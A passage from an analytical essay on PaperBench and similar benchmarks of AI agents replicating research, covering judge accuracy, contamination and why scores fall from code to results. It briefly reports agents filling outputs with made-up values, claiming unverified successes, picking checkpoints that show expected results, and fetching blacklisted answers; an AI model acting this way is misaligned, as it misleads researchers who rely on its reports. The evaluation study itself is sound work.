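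The same problem affects their comparison with AiScientist, the team of specialist agents that Chen and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues report 39.7% for ReproAgent and 30.5% for AiScientist, both using Gemini 3 Flash. They conclude that ReproAgent is about 9 points better, but AiScientist's score is for the full benchmark.

The weight of code helps show who was probably ahead. If code carries 55% of the full score and AiScientist had scored 39.7% on it, code would have contributed 21.8 points (0.55 × 39.7). AiScientist would then have needed a combined score of 19% (8.7 / 0.45) on execution and results to earn the other 8.7 points.

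No agent in the 2025 runs had a combined score close to 19%. If AiScientist's was below 19%, its code-development score was higher than ReproAgent's. With a combined score of 10%, for example, its code-development score would have been 47%. ReproAgent could therefore be behind AiScientist despite appearing to lead, although the unnamed judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments makes the comparison less certain.

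OpenAI's models show a much larger gap between the variants. GPT-5.5 scored 29.45% on the full benchmark with Codex, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5% on Code-Dev with BasicAgent. Removing the harder requirements explained almost all of the gap for o1, but it can't do so here.

GPT-5.5's code-development score in the full run was at most 58% (29.45 / 0.51), assuming it scored zero on execution and results and using the lowest of the main estimates of code's weight. GPT-5.6 Sol's Code-Dev score is therefore at least 32 points higher. Some of that gap presumably comes from the newer model, and some may come from the scaffold. GPT-5.5 might also have written more code if it had not needed to run experiments, though o1 did not show this effect.

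The judges also differed. GPT-5.4 marked the full run and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the Code-Dev runs, so part of the gap could come from one judge being stricter than the other. Starace and colleagues avoided most of these problems with o1 by using the same model, scaffold and judge for both variants. A similar pair of runs with a 2026 model would show whether current agents write better code when it won't be executed.

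## How reliably each kind of requirement is graded

A language model grades every requirement on PaperBench. When Starace and colleagues compared its grades with those of human graders, it was most accurate on result-match requirements and least accurate on code-development requirements. Agents earn most of their points on code development, so the least reliable grades affect their scores most.

### How the judge marks one requirement

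When a submission is too long for the judge's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the judge ranks the files by relevance to the requirement and reads at most the top ten. It sees only file names and folders when ranking, so it is more likely to pick out the frequency prior calculation in frequency_prior.py than in utils.py. If the ranking leaves out a relevant file, the judge can wrongly fail the requirement, because it treats anything missing as a failure. This should happen less often with newer models, which have longer context windows.

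The judge then describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a mark of 0 or 1 with an explanation. For the frequency prior, the description might require the code to calculate the log odds of forgetting from the training set. A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the mark from the judge's answer and checks that it is valid.

Grading one submission uses about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Rubrics average 416 leaves, so each leaf's mark takes about 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens. Marks can change if the judge grades the same submission again, because the model's answers vary between calls.

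### Testing the judge against people

To measure the judge's accuracy, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a set of partial replications that people graded by hand. It covers five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a separate set for development. Some of the replications were new, while others were modified versions of the original authors' code. The team treated the human marks as correct and compared the judge's marks with them, using three standard measures:

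- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the requirements actually met that the judge passes.
- F1 combines the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a submission meets 50 requirements, and the judge passes 40, 36 of them correctly. Precision is 36/40, or 90%, and recall is 36/50, or 72%. F1 is then 0.80, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

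The table shows F1 for the five models that Starace and colleagues tested as judges, averaged over the papers.

| Judge | All requirements | Code-development | Execution | Result-match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
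| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini because it was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They estimated that a human expert would need 12 hours per paper, or $1,200 at $100 an hour.

o3-mini's grading was almost nine tenths of the way from random marks to perfect agreement on result-match requirements, about two thirds of the way on execution, and only half on code-development. Every judge did best on result-match, and all but GPT-4o-mini did worst on code-development.

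Code is probably harder to grade than results because the judge has to work out what a program would do, and the relevant lines may be spread over several files. To grade a result, the judge often only has to compare a table with a claim in the paper, or find that the table is missing.

Starace and colleagues consider an F1 of 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code. That seems reasonable for the large differences they found in 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.4% against GPT-4o's 7.7%, but it gives less support to a ranking of systems a few points apart. The 0.72 is also the relevant figure for Code-Dev, where the judge grades only code. The better-known overall F1 of 0.83 includes the two kinds of requirement that are easier to grade.

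Similar graders for other benchmarks have about the same accuracy. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI systems that write research reports, model judges had an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against people on pass-or-fail criteria. Agreement between people was at least 12 points higher. The automated grader in *RECLAIM*, which decides whether an agent reproduced a machine-learning claim, reached 0.82 against human graders on 396 runs.

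JudgeEval's 0.94 is probably based on fewer than 200 marks, because the average rubric has only 28 result-match requirements. Agents may also make different mistakes from those in JudgeEval's test replications, especially the replications based on the authors' own code.

The human marks may not be fully reliable either. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark on replicating social science, three people with research experience graded each of 128 steps in agents' work. Their agreement was 0.591 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That work was different, and PaperBench's narrow requirements should be easier to agree on. But some of the disagreements between o3-mini and the human graders may still be human mistakes.

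### What F1 leaves out

F1 doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too harsh. The formula can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails).

False passes raise an agent's score and false fails lower it, but both lower the judge's F1. A judge that makes mostly false passes can therefore have the same F1 as one that makes mostly false fails.

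To see how large the effect can be, let t be the true score, p the share of unmet requirements that the judge wrongly passes, and f the share of met requirements that it wrongly fails. If mistakes are equally likely on heavily and lightly weighted leaves, the reported score is

t × (1 − f) + (1 − t) × p.

The next table applies this to three imaginary judges. In a test where half of the requirements are met, each would have an F1 of 0.72, the same as o3-mini on code.

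| Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | True score 5% | True score 50% | True score 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 60% | 10% | 62% | 75% | 89% |
| Balanced | 28% | 28% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Harsh | 7% | 40% | 10% | 34% | 57% |

Even the balanced judge is right on average only for the middling score. It raises the low score by 25 points because almost every requirement is unmet and could be wrongly passed, and it lowers the high score by 25 points because almost every requirement is met and could be wrongly failed. A judge with balanced errors therefore makes weak and strong agents look more alike than they are.

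Across all three kinds of requirement, o3-mini's precision and recall were both 0.83, which suggests that false passes and false fails were about equally common. Starace and colleagues did not publish precision and recall for each kind, so its errors on code could be mostly false passes or mostly false fails.

The published scores rule out a judge that wrongly passes 60% of unmet requirements in weak submissions. Such a judge would give an empty repository about 60%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 5.0% on code. The judge, o3-mini, can therefore have passed at most about 5% of the unmet requirements in Gemini's submissions.

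The false-pass rate may rise as agents produce better submissions, even if the judge stays the same. The judge can easily mark a requirement as failed when there is no code to read, but one wrong formula in a long, tidy repository is much harder to catch.

False passes matter less when scores are high. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on Code-Dev, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Even if Opus 4.6 had passed half of all unmet requirements and made no other mistakes, the true score would be (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 86%. None of the three imaginary judges could give a score as high as 93%, because they would wrongly fail at least 10% of the requirements in a perfect submission. Opus 4.6 must therefore have wrongly failed less than 10% of the requirements that were met in these submissions.

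Very low scores are the most sensitive to grading errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.7% on result-match requirements would equal about four of the 566 leaves if all had equal weight, so a handful of false passes per run could account for the whole score. But o1 scored 0.0% with both scaffolds in its 12-hour runs, so the judge evidently didn't give false passes often.

In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark on finding details in crowded images, the automatic grader's errors were mostly false passes. People checked 1,800 of its marks and disagreed with 64, of which 61 were false passes and three were false fails. The grader's F1 was 0.96, but its marks put accuracy on the benchmark at 47.3% when the true figure was 44.1%. The answers it graded were short, which makes them much easier to check than a research repository.

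### Whether code that looks right is right

The judge grades code development without running the code, so it matters how often plausible code is wrong. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SA-Bench* by breaking 30 machine-learning papers from 2025 into 1,491 specific claims about how the code should work. One claim gives the batch size, the number of training epochs and three settings for generating images.

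Four models attempted each paper with three scaffolds. GPT-5.5 then compared the code with each claim, without running the code, and gave a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The average over all 360 attempts was 0.221. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged 0.301.

About 39% of the claims scored zero. In 40.8% of these cases, or about one in six of all claims, the agent had written code with recognizable names that did something different from what the paper described. In another 16.2% of the zero-scoring cases, the agent left placeholders unfilled. Hu and colleagues sorted the cases by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations, so the percentages are approximate.

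A hurried judge would pass this kind of mistake, because a function called frequency_prior seems to implement the frequency prior unless someone checks the calculation. GPT-5.5 caught these cases, so a judge can detect them by reading, but *SA-Bench* doesn't show how many o3-mini would have caught.

For most models, running the code did little to make it more faithful to the papers. The OpenHands scaffold, which has the agent run its code and fix any errors, raised the average score over BasicAgent's by at most 0.014 for three of the four models and by 0.093 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Code can run without errors and still implement the wrong method, so passing an execution requirement is weak evidence that the code is correct.

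Scores on *SA-Bench* are much lower than on Code-Dev, where ReproAgent reached 73.7% with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stricter grading may explain part of the difference, but the papers, scaffolds and claims also differ, and one claim can combine several details that all have to be right. Grading the same repositories by both methods would show how much the grading matters.

Hu and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-5.5's scores by hand and agreed with about 87%. Most disagreements were about whether the core of a method was incomplete or missing altogether. The reviewers judged scores that GPT-5.5 had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

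*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a more basic failure. The study had language models solve 421 short programming problems and compared a judge that only reads the answers with tests that run them. After extra training, one model began to produce broken code, for unknown reasons. About 67% of its answers were not valid Python, nearly always because of a misplaced closing bracket.

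The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, still approved 60.6% of the invalid answers, about the same false-pass rate as the generous judge in the earlier example. It approved 83.4% of the valid answers. More than half of the answers it approved were code that could not run.

The judge was an older model, probably weaker than o3-mini and weaker still than the judges in use by late 2026. It may also have treated a stray bracket as a minor error in an otherwise correct solution. On PaperBench, the same error would stop the whole file from running, but the file might still earn its code-development marks.

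Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that pass a syntax check alongside any score from a judge. This would be easy to add to Code-Dev, since the check doesn't require a GPU or running the code. It would catch stray brackets but not a wrong formula.

### Changing the judge

PaperBench evaluations no longer all use the same judge. Starace and colleagues used o3-mini, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for AiScientist, and Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6. Newer judges are probably more accurate, as Starace and colleagues expected, but changing the judge can change scores even when the agents' work stays the same.

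*OneDayAgent* (2026), which describes an agent system for long tasks, reports scores from two judge models for the same run. The score fell from 80.39% with Gemini 3 Pro to 77.27% when the developers later regraded the run with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer judge was stricter in several ways, such as checking that files existed instead of relying on the agent's description. It also identified a few partial successes that the older judge had missed.

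A shift like that does little harm if it affects every agent equally. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the alternative judges were more lenient by a roughly constant amount, and the ranking of models did not change. No judge favored models from its own family by more than 0.03. If this holds for PaperBench, favoritism by Opus 4.6 is unlikely to affect Qwen's ranking much. The two Claude models in that comparison scored below GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max.

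The ranking isn't always so stable. *MirrorBench* (2026), which tests how closely AI systems can imitate human users in conversation, reports that the same system scored anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.81 on one measure depending on the judge. It warns that the order of models can change too. Judging whether a conversation seems human is more subjective than marking a narrow coding requirement, so PaperBench scores should vary less. But of the three kinds of requirement, code development leaves the most room for judgment, so a new judge is most likely to change those marks.

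Inspect Evals tells users of its PaperBench version to keep the same judge when they compare agents. Its judge works only with OpenAI models because of how it counts tokens, so users would have to change the program to use Opus 4.6 as the judge. For scores that already come from different judges, the best remedy would be to run each judge on JudgeEval and report precision and recall for each kind of requirement. Qwen doesn't report these figures for Opus 4.6.

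### Code that models may have seen before

Even a perfect judge couldn't tell whether an agent worked out a piece of code or remembered it from the authors' repository. If the agent remembered it, the code-development marks would be correct, but they would overstate the agent's ability to replicate a paper it had never seen.

In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for their code to have appeared in training data and inflated scores. That no longer holds, because models released in 2026 could have been trained on code from 2024. Starace and colleagues also pointed out that the papers' original repositories are often incomplete and don't include a reproduce.sh.

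Because the repositories are incomplete, the full benchmark still has some protection against remembered code: an agent has to fill the gaps and get everything to run on a fresh machine. Code-Dev has much less protection, since an agent that remembers only the central method can earn marks for each correct piece without a reproduce.sh. In the xKG experiments, adding code chosen for one paper more than tripled BasicAgent's score on that paper, which suggests how much remembered code could help.

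The blacklist is still useful against agents that look up the answer. In 2025, the check of agents' logs found violations in 1.5% of all runs, but in about a tenth of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs. Because the check looks for blacklisted addresses, it could miss a copy of the code at another address or inside an installable package. It also can't detect anything a model has memorized.

Later evaluations may not include the same checks. For another coding benchmark, NL2Repo-Bench, Qwen blocked commands for downloading the target repository to prevent cheating. Qwen didn't mention any blocking or log checks in its note on PaperBench. It may have used the standard blacklist without saying so, but readers can't tell whether any runs were disqualified.

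PaperBench's rubrics are a second possible source of contamination. They have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them as well as on the papers' code. A model that had memorized a rubric could use it to decide what to prioritize, even if the paper's code was not in its training data.

Contamination should raise code-development scores the most. Remembered code may also be more likely to run, which would raise execution scores. Contamination does little to raise result-match scores directly, because the agent already has the published results in the paper and still has to regenerate them.

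The size of the effect in 2026 is unknown. Much of the rise in Code-Dev scores since 2025 is surely real, because the same models also became far better at other programming tasks. Starace and colleagues kept another set of papers private for OpenAI's use. Comparing a new model's code-development scores on those papers and on the public 20 would give a rough estimate of how much the model gains from having seen the answers, if the two sets are similarly difficult.

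## What the drop from code to results says about where replication fails

Starace and colleagues think, based on the scores for each kind of requirement, that models can write a lot of code but don't manage to integrate, test and run it well enough to get results. They add, based on the agents' logs, that models make detailed plans and then fail to carry them out.

The scores fit this explanation, but they don't establish it. It depends on three premises:

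- The code-development score shows how much correct code an agent wrote.
- The execution score shows how much of that code ran.
- Nothing except running the code separates the two scores.

All three are doubtful, and several other explanations predict a similar drop.

### Whether the code was correct

PaperBench's judge grades code by reading it, and its grades agree only moderately with human grades. If a third of o1's passes on code were wrong and the judge made no other mistakes, o1 would have written correct code for 29% of the code requirements by weight, not 43.3%. Incorrect code would then explain some of the apparent failure to run code.

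A grader may find more of these failures if it can compare an agent's code with an implementation known to work. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) made this possible by testing agents on 30 physics papers that experts had already reproduced. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. The largest drop, 35 points, was between understanding the method and writing correct code.

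These figures show that where the scores drop depends partly on the grader. If a grader misses errors in the code, the score falls later, when the program crashes or gives the wrong answer. Physics simulations differ from machine-learning experiments, so the figures don't show how much of o1's code was wrong.

### Whether the execution score measures running

An agent can fail an execution requirement because it never wrote the experiment, left it out of reproduce.sh or ran only some of the required setups. Only a crash, or a program that never finishes, is clearly a failure to run code.

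Starace and colleagues don't report how often each of these happened or how many submissions had no reproduce.sh. One could answer most of these questions with the logs from the graders' runs.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that an agent that reproduced a number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave identical repositories. Outside researchers often lack the evidence to tell them apart. Of the systems surveyed, 83% have released code, but only 38% have released random seeds and run records.

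### Ratios between the scores

Dividing one score by another seems to show how much of an agent's work makes it through each stage. The table repeats the ratios given earlier for o1's 36-hour runs and for people, and adds the ratios for o1's 12-hour runs.

| | Execution ÷ code-development | Result-match ÷ execution | Result-match ÷ code-development |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, BasicAgent, 12 hours | 29% | 0% | 0% |
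| o1, IterativeAgent, 12 hours | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 17% | 19% | 3% |
| People, 48 hours | 28% | 44% | 12% |

The 10% is not the probability that a piece of o1's code ran given that it was correct, because calculating that would require following the same pieces of code through both stages. For example, if 10 of 100 correct pieces ran, the probability would be 10%.

PaperBench doesn't pair its requirements in this way, and a submission can pass an execution requirement after failing the requirement for the code that step depends on. The ratios also divide one average over papers by another, so a few papers with high execution scores can raise the ratio even if scores on the other papers stay the same.

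The two 12-hour rows for o1 show how misleading the ratio can be. With IterativeAgent, o1 wrote more than twice as much acceptable code as with BasicAgent, while its execution score stayed the same within the error. The ratio fell from 29% to 10% because o1 wrote more acceptable code, not because it became worse at running code. By this ratio, o1 with BasicAgent appears to match people, although their execution score was more than three times as high.

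A similar ratio, of execution score to modeling score, can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. On *PAPERBENCHX*, the benchmark of papers from the natural sciences and robotics, four of the ten agents scored higher on execution than on modeling. The ratio for Tencent's HY3 was 110%.

### Why a drop could appear even if all correct code ran

An experiment usually needs several pieces of code, so an agent can write most of them and still be unable to run the experiment. If an execution requirement needs k pieces, and the agent gets each one right independently with probability c, the probability of getting them all right is cᵏ. The table uses the code-development scores of o1 with IterativeAgent (43.3%) and of people (72.4%) as c.

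| Pieces of code needed | o1 has all of them | People have all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 72% |
| 2 | 19% | 52% |
| 3 | 8% | 38% |
| 4 | 4% | 27% |
| 5 | 2% | 20% |
| Actual execution score | 4.5% | 20.4% |

If each experiment needed about four or five pieces of code, incomplete code alone would produce execution scores close to the real ones, even if every complete program ran perfectly. This would also explain why the proportional drop is larger for o1 than for people, without assuming that o1 is worse at running code.

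The calculation is too simple to show that this is what happened. An agent that gets one part of an experiment right is probably more likely to get the other parts right, which makes complete programs more common. A program with some code errors, such as a wrong formula, may also still run. On the other hand, many experiments need far more than five pieces. The forgetting paper's rubric has 31 code-development requirements for every execution requirement. The third premise therefore fails, because differences in how much code each requirement needs could account for much of the gap.

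### Other explanations

There are at least six alternatives to Starace and colleagues' explanation, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Small errors compound | Success falls steeply as a task needs more parts |
| The code has hidden errors | Programs run but give wrong results |
| Agents stop early or plan their time badly | Time is left over, and making agents continue helps |
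| Hardware and time are too limited | Agents use up what they have, and more of it helps |
| Agents shrink experiments so that they finish quickly | Runs are short and omit parts of the original experiment |
| The paper leaves out information | People fail too, and access to the authors' code helps |

If Starace and colleagues' explanation is right, many programs should crash or never run, and agents that can test and repair their code should do better. Several of these causes could affect the same submission.

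### Compounding errors and crashes

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of compounding. Its benchmark, AutoExperiment, takes the working code for four machine-learning papers and removes one or more functions, averaging 26 lines each. The agent gets the remaining code, a prepared software environment, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. To pass, it must restore the functions and report every result within 5% of the original code's output.

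The agent doesn't have to organize a repository or write reproduce.sh, so most of the integration work is already done. If errors simply compound, the pass rate with two functions missing should be about the square of the pass rate with one.

| Model | One function missing | Square of that rate | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
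| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

The actual rates are close to the squares or somewhat lower. Kim and colleagues used at most 100 tasks per setting, so chance could explain most of the differences. With five functions missing, most models almost never passed. These models are about as old as PaperBench's first agents, which had to write every function themselves.

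Some of the decline may have other causes. Tasks with two missing functions had more results to check, an average of about nine instead of six. Each agent was also limited to 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of model use, which left less for each function when several were missing. Still, compounding is enough to explain a very steep fall even when the environment and the commands are ready.

AutoExperiment also supports Starace and colleagues' explanation. The agents' first attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, and more than half of the crashed runs never recovered. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks when it could choose its own steps and debug as it went, but only 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed sequence. For o3-mini, the difference was smaller, 33.3% against 27.8%. Getting code to run was clearly difficult for models of that generation.

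However, code that runs can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues report that 29.1% of runs recovered from a crash and 18.6% ended with correct code. If the second group is part of the first, about a third of the repaired programs still gave wrong results.

### Errors that don't stop the program

An agent can see from a crash that something is wrong, but many of the errors in PRBench were in programs that ran to the end. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that had to model atomic nuclei with equations in which the particles and the forces on them depend on each other. The agent instead solved a simpler equation with fixed forces. It got the total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei roughly right, but the energies of single particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was half a million.

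In another task, the agent left out one step that rearranges data before a Fourier transform, which converts between frequencies and times. This moved a laser pulse from the center of the output to outside the part the agent saved, so almost all the saved intensities were zero.

The agents rarely traced such results to their cause. Qiu and colleagues found almost no sign of basic checks, such as trying the program on a simple case with a known answer. Some agents that ran into trouble gave up on the simulation and filled the output files with values from a made-up formula.

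To fully reproduce a paper, an agent had to score more than 90% on each of four measures, and no agent did this for any paper. The best agent scored 92% for following instructions and producing all the required files, so its submissions usually looked complete.

These findings support one part of Starace and colleagues' explanation, that agents don't test their work well. But testing can mean checking either that a program runs or that its answer is right. *RECLAIM*, which tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers from 2025 with one result to reproduce from each, has evidence on both. Small trial runs, which mainly check that a program runs, were only somewhat more common in successful attempts (62%) than in failed ones (49%).

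Checking against the paper seems to matter more. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they compared the rebuilt part with a number in the paper before starting the expensive experiment. The agents' most common mistake was rebuilding a method without this check, which was the main failure in 63 of the 400 attempts. A language model labeled the attempts after reading their logs, and agents that make checks may be better in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that checks cause success.

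### Stopping early

Most of the models in PaperBench's main experiment often stopped before their time was up. Early stopping explains some of their low totals, but not the drop between code and execution. When IterativeAgent made o1 keep working, only its code-development score rose. If early stopping had caused the drop, the extra work should have narrowed it.

*RECLAIM* reports similar evidence from newer models. It budgeted computing time for each attempt based on an estimate of what the experiment needed, and failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their budget. For the papers with the largest budget, 96 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, agents used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

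An agent may leave time unused because it can't fix an error, or because it wrongly believes it has succeeded. In RECLAIM, the agents claimed success in 128 attempts, but the grader confirmed only 73. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes and had 10. Making an agent continue would not help much if it can't tell that its result is wrong.

Poor planning is harder to rule out. IterativeAgent gives the model more working time but no guidance on how to divide it. A model could spend so much of the 12 hours adding code that it has too little time left to run any of it. This would produce the pattern o1 showed, and it fits the poor planning in the agents' logs.

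### Hardware and time limits

The 12-hour limit on the graders' run can't explain the low execution scores, because every script finished within it. The agents' time limit was probably not the main cause either, since tripling it barely raised o1's execution and result-match scores.

People reached an execution score of 20.4% on three papers, mostly using the same type of GPU as the agents. The hardware therefore allowed a much higher score than the agents achieved, at least on those papers, though people had 48 hours.

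Other benchmarks show that tight limits can cause runs to fail. *RECLAIM* reports that the NatureBench benchmark gave agents four hours per task and attributed 24.4% of failed runs to too little time or budget. In PRBench, some programs ran out of memory because the agent stored huge tables made up mostly of zeros, though a more compact format would have fit within the limit.

Limits can also have an indirect effect, because an agent that expects an experiment to take too long may replace it with a much smaller one that finishes in minutes. PaperBench's scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, which is consistent with this but equally consistent with crashes and missing experiments.

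### Choosing a smaller experiment

A researcher with one hour may learn something useful by running an experiment with a smaller model and less data, as long as it still tests the paper's claim. But on PaperBench, this smaller version may fail an execution requirement that names every dataset, even if the code is correct and runs well.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) studies how well agents make this kind of choice. It introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour to recreate that figure using a seventh of a GPU. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the instructions ask for the most faithful smaller version.

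They then trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, to direct a coding agent on these tasks. In the evaluation, Faraday used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 to write code. Comparing Faraday with Codex alone therefore helps separate the effect of decisions about the experiment from the effect of programming skill.

Faraday's average score was 8% higher than that of Codex alone on 68 tasks from papers outside Faraday's training set, when both had one hour and the same hardware. It scored higher than both Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of those tasks. Falck and colleagues also tried to improve Codex by rewriting its instructions 24 times in response to its mistakes, but this made little difference.

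The examples suggest what Faraday did better. One figure came from a paper about training a small neural network to produce a precisely timed signal. When training failed at first, the coding agent tried to set the network's values by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network, which was the purpose of the experiment. Working alone, Codex steered the network towards the right signal and then chose a saved version that showed the expected result. Both versions would run, but only Faraday's tested the paper's claim.

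Faraday was about as good as Claude at implementing methods faithfully, but Faraday's experiments had more depth and better supported the paper's claim, and its figures matched the originals more closely. Because a strong coding model was available in every comparison, this is the clearest evidence that some replication failures come from choosing the wrong experiment.

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on scores from a language-model judge and evaluated it with the same kind of judge, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what such a judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen cases where the judge already scored Faraday clearly higher. The study doesn't show that better choices would have raised o1's scores in 2025, when crashes were a larger problem.

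### Information missing from the paper

If papers leave out important details, even a perfect programmer may get different results. PaperBench's addenda reduce this problem but can't remove it. Missing details could explain why the people in the study scored only 8.9% on result match, but so could having only 48 hours.

*RECLAIM* cites a 2019 study by Raff, who tried to replicate 255 papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. Raff failed with the rest despite a sustained effort, but most of the papers were reproducible, so missing information is unlikely to explain result-match scores near zero.

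RECLAIM offers a more direct comparison by grouping papers according to what their authors released. Its strongest agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and trained models were all available, 27% when it had to train the model, and 12% when it had to write the code. Access to the authors' work clearly helps, but it both supplies details that the paper omits and saves the agent from writing the program. The groups also contain different papers, so some of the difference may come from the papers themselves.

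Even with everything available, the strongest agent RECLAIM tested failed on 59% of the papers, so missing information in the text can't be the main reason for those failures. RECLAIM didn't test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google because of the cost, so stronger agents might do better.

In another 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but its result fell outside the allowed range. These failures could come from chance, different hardware, a small mistake or a number in the paper that no one can reproduce. RECLAIM had no human replications that could separate these causes.

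*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) compares the agent's program with the authors' code instead of the published number, using papers on recommendation systems, time series and graphs. This helps because if the authors' code also misses the published number, the paper is at fault. But the comparison assigns a performance of zero to programs that can't run, so its average still mixes crashes with inaccurate results.

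Agents can also guess wrong when a paper leaves out information. PRBench's experts reproduced every task from its paper, but agents often filled gaps with the most common modern choice. In one case, an agent read an older particle-physics paper using today's notation and mistook one quantity's symbol for another's. The paper left room for the error, but a careful reader could have avoided it.

### When the software is already installed

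*PAPERBENCHX*, released in October 2026, removes several of these obstacles because the agent starts with the scientific software installed and has to reproduce only one key experiment. Its 93 tasks cover 12 research areas, and time limits range from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7 hours.

The drop comes at validation, where the ten agents averaged 42.9%, compared with 62.7% on modeling and 61.8% on execution. The medians over all 930 attempts fall even further, from 73.5% on execution to 40.0% on validation.

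Complete reproductions, which require a score above 90%, were rare. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, completed 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). On 71 tasks, no agent scored above 90%. Average scores by field ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on computational materials science.

PAPERBENCHX also reports a conditional frequency, which the PaperBench ratios can't provide. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, 53 (17.4%) were complete reproductions. Of the other 626 attempts, 27 (4.3%) were. Attempts that did well on the earlier stages were therefore about four times as likely to succeed, but more than four in five of them were still incomplete.

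A submission can score 80% on modeling and still have one wrong setting that ruins the result. In a task on smartphone antennas, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 both ran the simulations and matched several secondary measurements, but neither matched the main result, the amount of signal that four of the antennas reflect. Astra had listed a critical length among its parameters but never used it in the model. In a task on coupling light into a chip, Kimi K3 had the highest modeling score, 83.6%, but its output included invalid numbers.

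Agents that took more steps scored slightly lower on average, although ten agents are too few to establish a trend. On another antenna task, Fable 5 scored 28.9% in 159 steps and GPT-6 Astra scored 27.4% in 464, but neither reproduced the paper's main result.

### What the two benchmarks show together

On *PAPERBENCHX*, the drop at validation is hard to attribute to hardware or an irreproducible result, because an expert had completed each experiment within the same resource limits. Packaging is also a less likely cause, because the environment was already prepared.

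The remaining possible causes are mistakes in the model or the analysis, and poor choices where the paper leaves room for interpretation. The examples of wrong settings and unused parameters support this. Late-2026 agents can usually get a prepared experiment to run, but they often don't notice that it is the wrong experiment or that its results are wrong.

The comparison doesn't show why the drop comes later than on PaperBench, because the models, subjects, scoring rules and amount of preparation all differ.

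The drop from code to results also can't show what went wrong for o1 in 2025. AutoExperiment is a better guide to models from that time, and crashes and compounding errors were both common in it. Starace and colleagues were probably right that running code was a serious obstacle for those agents, but the size of the drop on PaperBench doesn't measure that obstacle, because some of the missing runs would have required code that the agents never wrote.

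Testing a 2026 model on PaperBench with and without a prepared environment would help separate the causes of the two drops. If preparation raised the execution score but not the result-match score, installation and packaging would explain much of the drop from code development to execution, and errors in the experiments would be the more likely cause of the drop from execution to result match. Researchers could then use the graders' logs to count how many of the remaining execution failures were crashes and how many were experiments the script never tried to run.
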